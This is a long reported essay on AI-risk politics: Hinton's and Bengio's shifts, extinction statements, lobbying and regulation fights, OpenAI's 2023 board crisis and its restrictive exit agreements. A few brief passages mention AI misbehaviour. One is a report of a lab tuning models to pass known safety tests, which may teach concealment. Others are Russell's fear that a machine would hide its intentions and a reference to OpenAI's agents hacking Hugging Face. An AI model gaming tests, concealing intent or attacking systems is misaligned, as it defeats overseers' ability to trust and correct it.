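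There is no sign that Google told Hinton to keep quiet. He said he would have felt obliged to consider his employer's interests, which is closer to self-censorship than to suppression. He also had less to fear than almost anyone else in the field, since he was famous and near the end of his career, and he had sold his company to Google for $44 million. Even he found it easier to speak after leaving, so speaking out is probably much harder for a young engineer with unvested equity.

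Yoshua Bengio changed his mind more gradually. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book and understanding the argument, but not letting it affect his work. Like many of Russell's critics, he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and too distant to prepare for.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 was better at reasoning, although its basic design had probably changed little. He now gave 90% odds that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He signed the pause letter, began reading about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

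Bengio thinks he and other researchers had preferred reassuring arguments because it is painful to think your life's work may be destructive. He admits biases may still affect his judgment. His forecast was a guess, and a psychological explanation of why people dismissed a danger doesn't show that the danger is real. But he had built his career on the technology he was now questioning, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The people he thanks at the end of the essay include David Krueger, the former student who had argued with him about this in 2015.

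### Twenty-two words

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, published a 22-word sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the academics who signed, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the chief executives. Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of its responsible AI work after dismissing Timnit Gebru, also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

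Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private. Hendrycks himself had left extinction out of a paper two years earlier because he expected academics to dislike it. But some of these leaders had already voiced their fears publicly. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

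Hendrycks kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about solutions could all sign it. It was also easy to sign because it committed no one to anything. A lab that followed the March letter would have had to stop training its next model, but the chief executives who signed the May statement went on building larger models. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of sincerity. They aren't good evidence of a marketing plan either, because Hendrycks's center first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it reached the labs afterwards.

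### What the ethics researchers objected to

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its first footnote, which annoyed Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written the paper. They replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded after Google dismissed her. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify machine-made text and images. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do. They also thought it encouraged people to trust a chatbot's answers, and to blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it.

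They also objected to the letter's priorities, because it did not address how companies were already taking artists' work without permission, using badly treated workers to filter disturbing material, and gathering power in a few hands. Gebru and her co-authors blamed these priorities on longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is one of the most important moral goals. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

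The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social effects of AI, made a similar case. Its chief adviser, Meredith Whittaker, said that large technology companies were using a "quasi-religious ideology" about extinction to promote their products. Its director, Amba Kak, complained that letters from industry leaders were determining who was treated as an expert. An editorial in Nature, which quoted Kak, added that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

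These critics wanted more regulation of products already on sale. DAIR's proposals would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, tell people when material is AI-generated, and take responsibility for what their systems produce. These rules would be useful whether or not anyone builds a superintelligent machine.

The charge that the warnings served as advertising is plausible but hard to test, as it was with GPT-2. The claim that they distracted from present harms is easier to examine, and the evidence is mixed. After a year of public extinction warnings, the European Union still adopted its AI Act in 2024, with rules on hiring software and other everyday uses of AI. The pause letter had also called for audits and for liability when AI causes harm.

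Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes a milder case for putting present harms first. It argues that superintelligence could be dangerous but is remote, so researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems. The argument relied on claims that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, and both claims were soon out of date. Brookings disclosed that Meta is a donor but said that donations had not influenced the article. DAIR's complaint about exploited workers holds up better because it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves.

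### What Ng and LeCun objected to

Andrew Ng and LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also accused companies of profiting from fear, but they were worried about rules that would restrict building and sharing AI. In an October 2023 interview, Ng said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt. He said these companies were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that lobbyists used this fear to argue for damaging laws. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) describes the quarrel that followed.

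LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" that would leave a few companies in control of AI. He called this regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. If a government required a license for every large model, for example, OpenAI could hire lawyers, security staff and auditors to get one, but a startup might not be able to afford them. Developers of open models also can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. If the law held developers responsible for what those people do with the copies, they might have to stop giving their models away.

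Altman had made this fear reasonable by supporting licenses for the makers of large models. Ng called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. LeCun accepted regulating products but thought regulating research and development would entrench the big companies. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported that he found it "incredibly arrogant" of his rivals to think only they could be trusted with AI.

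Meta, LeCun's employer, had an interest in this argument because it was giving away its Llama models and stood to lose from restrictions on open source. Gebru's rules would also have gone against Meta's interests, since they would apply to Meta as much as to OpenAI. The critics also disagreed about how fear affects regulation. The Nature editorial argued that it led to too little regulation, while Ng thought it led to too much. They could both be partly right if lawmakers wrote rules for frontier models and neglected everything else.

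### Replies to the charge

Hinton replied to Ng that the theory didn't fit his resignation from Google, because he had left to speak about the existential threat. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to lock up AI research. Hinton's point refutes the claim that the whole warning was a corporate plot, but not LeCun's weaker claim that companies can make use of an honest warning.

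Hassabis denied seeking regulatory capture. He said there were three kinds of risk: harms such as misinformation and bias, deliberate misuse, and the loss of control over very capable systems. He didn't want to start work on the last of these "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening", according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. Bengio is hard to accuse of ignoring present harms, because he had worked for years on discrimination and on ethical guidelines for AI before he worried much about extinction.

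The biggest technology companies also mostly avoided warning of extinction. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Mark Zuckerberg had called the fear of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid. If extinction warnings generally helped sales, more of the people selling AI would probably give them.

This is a weaker defense of OpenAI, which needed attention and investors more than Microsoft did. But Altman talked less about extinction as his company and its sales grew, and he left it out of his long September 2024 essay on AI's future. He may have become more optimistic or found the subject no longer useful.

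### California's SB 1047

Companies' talk about regulation is easier to judge against an actual bill. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

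OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that a state law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After Wiener made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not endorse it. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

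These positions don't fit Ng's theory very well. A company that wanted to use safety law against small rivals should have liked a bill that exempted almost all of them, but OpenAI fought it. Ng and LeCun opposed it too, partly because of what it might do to open models.

OpenAI's opposition fits ordinary self-interest better. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had told the Senate that the risks called for government intervention, and a license would have been stricter than anything in Wiener's bill. OpenAI may sincerely have preferred a federal law, which is a reasonable view, but Congress wasn't close to passing one. Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. It bargained to weaken the bill and then accepted it, though the bill would have bound Anthropic and most of the industry opposed it.

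### Money for candidates

The companies and their executives then began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that the network wanted a federal framework for AI instead of state rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

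Its first major target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had backed AI regulation and was running for Congress. One of its committees spent over $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Bores lost the primary in June 2026.

OpenAI said the Brockmans had given the money in a personal capacity. Brockman had written that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and in September 2026 he signed the White House's voluntary safety accord for OpenAI. Leading the Future also says it wants national rules, but it opposes any that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and it spent heavily to defeat a candidate best known for supporting safety rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, accused industry leaders of giving "lip service to regulation"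 because of public opinion.

Brockman's donation is consistent with self-interest, because strict rules could delay OpenAI's products while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it doesn't prove what OpenAI as a company wanted. The New York Times reported in September that the couple had backed out of giving the group another $25 million. They might have changed their minds about its aims or wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the couple's total spending on the midterms at $50 million, mainly for Republicans.

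Meta started its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation. This was consistent with its leaders never having signed the extinction statement.

Anthropic funded the other side, giving at least $40 million to Public First Action, which wants more government oversight and opposes federal laws that would override state laws. Public First also sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener's campaign for Congress, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

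This cost Anthropic money and supported rules that would bind it, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a signature. But LeCun could say that this is what he predicted. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that Amodei, in a 2025 article on transparency rules, noted that Anthropic already published most of what he wanted the law to require, so such rules would burden a newcomer more than Anthropic.

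### Anthropic's draft bill

By July 2026 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating frontier models. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes them, Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block dangerous releases from its first day, as aviation regulators can ground a plane. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, with voluntary reviews at first. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. Critics again feared that certification would favor large companies, though all three plans would cover only the most powerful models and so spare most startups.

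In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

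This bill would require Anthropic to test its models, publish the findings, submit to evaluation and protect whistleblowers, and it would let a judge take the company's main product off the market. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done". He also thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives.

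Other parts of the draft suit the company. AI labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. The draft would also forbid every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic lost access to two of its models from June 12 to July 1 because of export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The clause would make a similar order harder to issue.

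A neutral lawyer might want a judge involved too. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon work in February, and a government that can shut down a company's products without going to court can use that power to punish the company. But a judge who has to find that a disaster is imminent may act too late, especially if, as Russell fears, a capable machine would hide its intentions.

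The draft would also replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthropic had given $40 million to opponents of overriding state law, but it had also written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The clause is consistent with that position if the draft counts as a strong law. If it doesn't, Anthropic was offering Congress a way to weaken California's rules.

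The bill's grounds for blocking a model leave out discrimination, stolen artwork and the treatment of workers, all concerns of Gebru and her colleagues. They had predicted roughly this outcome if fears of catastrophe set the agenda. If Congress prefers the stricter FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's response will be better evidence of its motives than the bill it wrote for itself.

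## OpenAI's board crisis and exit agreements, 2023 to 2024

On November 17, 2023, less than six months after Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction, OpenAI's board fired him. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's charter put humanity ahead of investors. Within five days, nearly all the staff had threatened to quit, Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him had agreed to leave.

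The directors said so little about why they fired Altman that outsiders had to guess, and many guessed that he had ignored some danger. Much better evidence came later from Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk ran a competing company and had an interest in embarrassing them, but the case forced people who had kept quiet for years to answer questions under oath.

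### Helen Toner's paper

Helen Toner, one of the directors, worked at the Georgetown University center that Open Philanthropy had paid to start. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. They argued that a promise is more believable when keeping it requires a sacrifice. One example was Anthropic, which had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, to avoid speeding up competition. They gave OpenAI credit for publishing an account of GPT-4's risks, but thought the release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it by pushing rivals to hurry.

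That November, The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper. He thought it could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and he told colleagues that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

Most chief executives would object if a director publicly praised a competitor. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, said in an October 2025 deposition that he had found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate". He recalled supporting, at least at one point, asking Toner to leave the board. Sutskever soon voted to fire Altman, so the objection to the paper can't have been only a matter of Altman's self-interest. But Toner's job was to look after a charity's mission, which made public criticism of the company easier to justify than it would be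 for an ordinary director.

Altman's alleged methods are harder to defend than his objection. Director Tasha McCauley testified that he had a pattern of misleading the board. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman gave another director a false account of McCauley's intentions about removing Toner.

The paper was probably not the main reason for the firing. Sutskever testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

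### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever supplied much of the written case against Altman. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, describes secret memos he sent to three fellow directors that autumn. One was 52 pages long. Fortune (2026) reported that at the trial in May 2026, he confirmed that he had written it and had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak.

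Part of the memo dealt with safety. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what OpenAI's lawyer Jason Kwon thought of the review for GPT-4 Turbo. A chief executive who misrepresents legal advice to get around a safety review would be a serious danger at a company like OpenAI.

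But Sutskever had not checked the story. He testified that he got it from Murati, along with the screenshots, and never spoke to Kwon. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several other people, but he wasn't aware that they had. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Murati later testified that Altman had told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

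Sutskever's confirmation of the memo deserves considerable weight because his financial interests were on OpenAI's side. He still owned a stake that he valued at about $7 billion at the trial, according to ABC7 News, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His testimony is good evidence that he believed what he wrote in 2023, but weaker evidence for the incidents he knew about only through Murati.

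### The staff letter

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it, three days after voting to fire Altman. He said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for advanced AI, also signed. She told the jury she had feared OpenAI would fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Signing therefore didn't necessarily mean that an employee trusted Altman or thought the directors were wrong about him.

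Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They had been about to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. If it fell through, many of them might have had to wait a long time for another chance to sell. Microsoft promised to match their pay, but that might not have covered everything they stood to lose.

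Altman's supporters were also campaigning. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". The testimony is secondhand, and Altman and Brockman could reasonably have seen the firing that way.

Nobody can say how many people signed out of loyalty and how many for the money, but the letter exposed a weakness in OpenAI's design. The directors had the legal power to remove a chief executive they distrusted, and they were supposed to ignore the effect on profits. But they couldn't sustain that decision when it was opposed by employees whose savings depended on the company's value.

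The directors also handled the staff badly. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. The signers quoted the remark in their letter, and Sutskever confirmed its substance in his deposition. Her answer was a defensible reading of the charter, since a charity that exists to protect humanity might have to close a dangerous company. But the directors had not named any danger, so employees had no reason to accept the loss of the company.

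OpenAI's lawyers have suggested that ties to Anthropic were another motive for the firing. Sutskever recalled that on the day after the firing, or possibly the Sunday, the directors discussed a proposal to merge with Anthropic and let it take over OpenAI's leadership. He remembered Toner as the most supportive, but didn't know which side had proposed the merger. Practical obstacles ended the talks very quickly. A lawyer for OpenAI brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, whose longtime leader, Holden Karnofsky, had married Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. These ties gave Toner a real conflict of interest in any merger, but they don't explain the firing well, because Sutskever had wanted Altman out for a year and strongly opposed the merger.

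### How much it was about safety

Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a few days, said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and that the problem concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

But the directors cared about honesty partly because of safety. They didn't work at the company, so they relied on Altman to tell them what it was building and how it tested its models. They complained that he hadn't told them about ChatGPT before OpenAI launched it. McCauley said the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher and doubted that the board could really oversee the business. According to Courthouse News, Toner said in her deposition that safety had become less of a priority as the commercial side grew. In her book, Karen Hao quotes Sutskever telling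 directors that Altman wasn't the person who should have "the finger on the button" for AGI.

The dispute was therefore about who could be trusted with dangerous technology, though no particular dangerous model seems to have caused it. Some directors also saw notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the New Yorker's description of all these documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei was by then a competitor, but several witnesses who made similar complaints were not.

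OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. By OpenAI's account, the lawyers found that a breakdown in trust had caused the firing, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They thought the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

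WilmerHale also criticized the old directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and Sutskever's testimony supports that criticism. The conclusion about safety is harder to assess because outsiders have only the company's summary. Tech Brew, summarizing the New Yorker's findings, reported that the investigation had produced no written report. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the lawyers treated Altman's candor about safety reviews as a safety question or only as a question of trust.

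The jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal. His claims were about the nonprofit's mission and money, so we can't infer from the verdict whether the directors had good reason to distrust Altman.

### The Superalignment team

The crisis also removed the most powerful supporter of OpenAI's long-term safety work. In July 2023 the company had announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control machines much smarter than people. OpenAI said it had no solution to this problem and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

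Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to the promised 20% (Kahn, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). It received a much smaller share in the ordinary quarterly budget. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in some of the decisions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

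The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the end. A share of 1% or 2% falls short of the first two. OpenAI could have argued that most of the share was still to come, but that argument became much weaker when the company closed the team after ten months.

Sources disagreed about the cause of the team's shortage of computing power. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another said the team had been short from the beginning, in which case revenge for the failed firing can't be the whole explanation. Managers also needed the same chips to serve customers, so safety research had to compete with products that made money.

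Sutskever and Leike resigned in the week of May 13, 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month, so he had an interest in making his old employer look careless. But most of Kahn's sources supported his complaint about computing power.

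Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". Kahn reported that they wanted to put more emphasis on testing the models under development and less on theoretical ways of controlling future ones. This is reasonable, since researchers can learn more from systems that already exist. But it is an odd reason to close this team, whose December 2023 paper reported experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

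Sutskever's parting statement was much friendlier. Hetzner (2024) reported that he wrote he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". In his deposition he said he had left because he had a big new vision that suited a new company. That may be the whole truth, but he published the statement three days before the public learned what OpenAI could do to the equity of former employees who criticized it.

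### What leavers had to sign

Vox reported on May 17 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement forbidding them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. A second Vox article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, described how the company got people to sign.

OpenAI told a departing employee in her termination letter that she had to sign a general release within 60 days to keep her vested units. The exit papers also included a promise not to criticize the company. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, the company held to the seven-day deadline. It warned another employee who wanted more time that not signing "could impact your equity".

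If a departing employee still refused to sign, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel her equity units, or to let her keep them but exclude her from the occasional sales in which staff sold units to investors. After one former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI switched from the first threat to the second, which put nearly the same pressure on him without formally taking away his units.

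OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity they had already earned in return for promising not to criticize the company, so the promise cost OpenAI nothing. The secrecy clause also made the arrangement last longer, because people who signed couldn't warn colleagues what to expect.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) put the stake he risked at nearly $2 million. They had a reason to stress the amount, since they were arguing for stronger legal protection and he was their leading example, but Kokotajlo himself had said his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

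Suppose someone in his position holds $2 million in vested units. If she signs, she keeps all of it. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the company will cancel the units should she refuse, her expected loss from refusing is $200,000. At even odds, it is $1 million. She gets no money for speaking, and if her warning is right, almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

The averages also understate how frightening the choice is. A family that lost $2 million, 85% of its wealth, would have about $350,000 left. Few people would risk that for a general right to criticize a former employer, and someone with no particular complaint in mind would have hardly any reason to, though she might discover one a year later. If OpenAI's value had doubled by then, she would stand to lose twice as much by speaking, provided she still held all her units.

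Because Kokotajlo hadn't signed, he could talk to reporters. William Saunders, who had resigned from the Superalignment team in February, answered "no comment" when asked why. DailyAI's *OpenAI’s superalignment meltdown* described him as apparently bound by a non-disparagement agreement. In June, after OpenAI had released former staff from these agreements, he publicly criticized AI companies. The timing is consistent with the agreement having kept him quiet, but doesn't prove it.

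### Altman's apology and the reversal

The day after the first Vox article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. So by the company's account, its managers had known about the problem for weeks before Vox published. Former employees learned only after publication that the company would fix it.

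Altman's claim that he didn't know about the clauses is hard to reconcile with the documents. Vox found his signature on the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held employees' equity, which included a power to cancel vested units. Kwon had signed a termination letter with the 60-day condition. OpenAI didn't directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had been included without Altman's knowledge.

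A busy executive may sign a long legal document without reading it, so the signature shows only that Altman could have known. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working at Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a court declaration and said he had lied to employees about his knowledge of these practices, Fortune (2025) reported. Neither man has produced a document that settles whether Altman knew what the clauses would do.

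On May 23 OpenAI repeated Altman's assurance about vested equity in a memo to former employees, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also dropped the promise not to criticize the company from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. CNBC reported in June that OpenAI would let current and former staff take part in share sales on equal terms, which addressed the other threat.

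The threat to cancel equity units could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, and OpenAI may well be right that it never did. The threat applied to every departing employee, whether or not they had a safety concern. It is among the clearest documented cases of a frontier lab using its contracts to restrict criticism. OpenAI dropped the threat within a week of it becoming public, once current employees were angry as well as former ones.

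### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed two members of its Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He said he shared the memo with some of the directors after a security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He also said managers later told him that the memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned again.

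The supposed leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had first removed sensitive information, and that colleagues often shared such documents. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

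Aschenbrenner doesn't deny sending the document, so OpenAI had an ordinary reason to discipline him. Whether the leak was a pretext depends largely on how OpenAI treated other employees who sent similar drafts to outsiders. The warning is more troubling if his account is accurate, because telling the directors responsible for overseeing the company about a weakness is not a leak. DailyAI mentioned speculation that the company had targeted the two men as allies of Sutskever, but gave no evidence for it.

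### Private worries at several labs

Employees elsewhere had similar worries but mostly expressed them in private. The State Department had commissioned a report on AI and national security from Gladstone AI, a small company whose staff spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo described the findings in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (2024).

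One employee said their lab had a lax approach to safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another feared that their lab couldn't contain an AGI, although its leaders thought one might arrive soon. Many technical staff privately doubted that their lab could keep a skilled attacker from stealing its models. A person with direct knowledge of one lab thought the lab was cheating on safety tests by adjusting its models to pass questions it knew in advance. Gladstone warned that such adjustments may just teach a model to hide dangerous behavior.

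The remarks are anonymous, and Gladstone selected them and did not attribute them to any company, so nobody can check them or know how typical they are. The four companies didn't immediately respond to Perrigo. Gladstone was also recommending strong government action, and alarming interviews helped its case.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said many of the interviewees expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they went public. This can keep a conscientious person silent even if her equity is safe. She may tell herself that she does more good by keeping her influence than by speaking out, and she may be right. But she can make the same argument before every launch, and it gets more persuasive as she is promoted.

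### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Saunders and five others signed by name. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

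The signers argued that AI companies know far more about the dangers of their systems than they have to tell anyone, and that employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They thought ordinary whistleblower laws, which focus on illegal acts, gave too little protection. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
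2. It should set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It should support open criticism, and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

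The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI who hadn't signed, argued on X that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought those staff might later publish what they had heard. This is a strong objection, because safety researchers who are kept out of meetings can't catch problems early. The signers had partly anticipated it by accepting that employees should use an anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But they didn't say who would decide that a channel had failed, and an employee who lost an argument might sincerely believe that it had.

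Another weakness was that the signers described no specific dangerous system or decision. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo's accusation that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI, an opinion many outsiders could have offered. He did give The New York Times one example that reporters could check, saying that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The incident did no known serious harm, but it showed that a company could skip the review that was supposed to come before a release, and that outsiders might hear about it only from an insider.

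OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline for employees. A company-run hotline meets only part of the second principle, because the signers wanted the channel to reach regulators and an independent body as well.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They said OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the government pays for some tips. They asked the SEC to investigate and to fine the company for each improper agreement.

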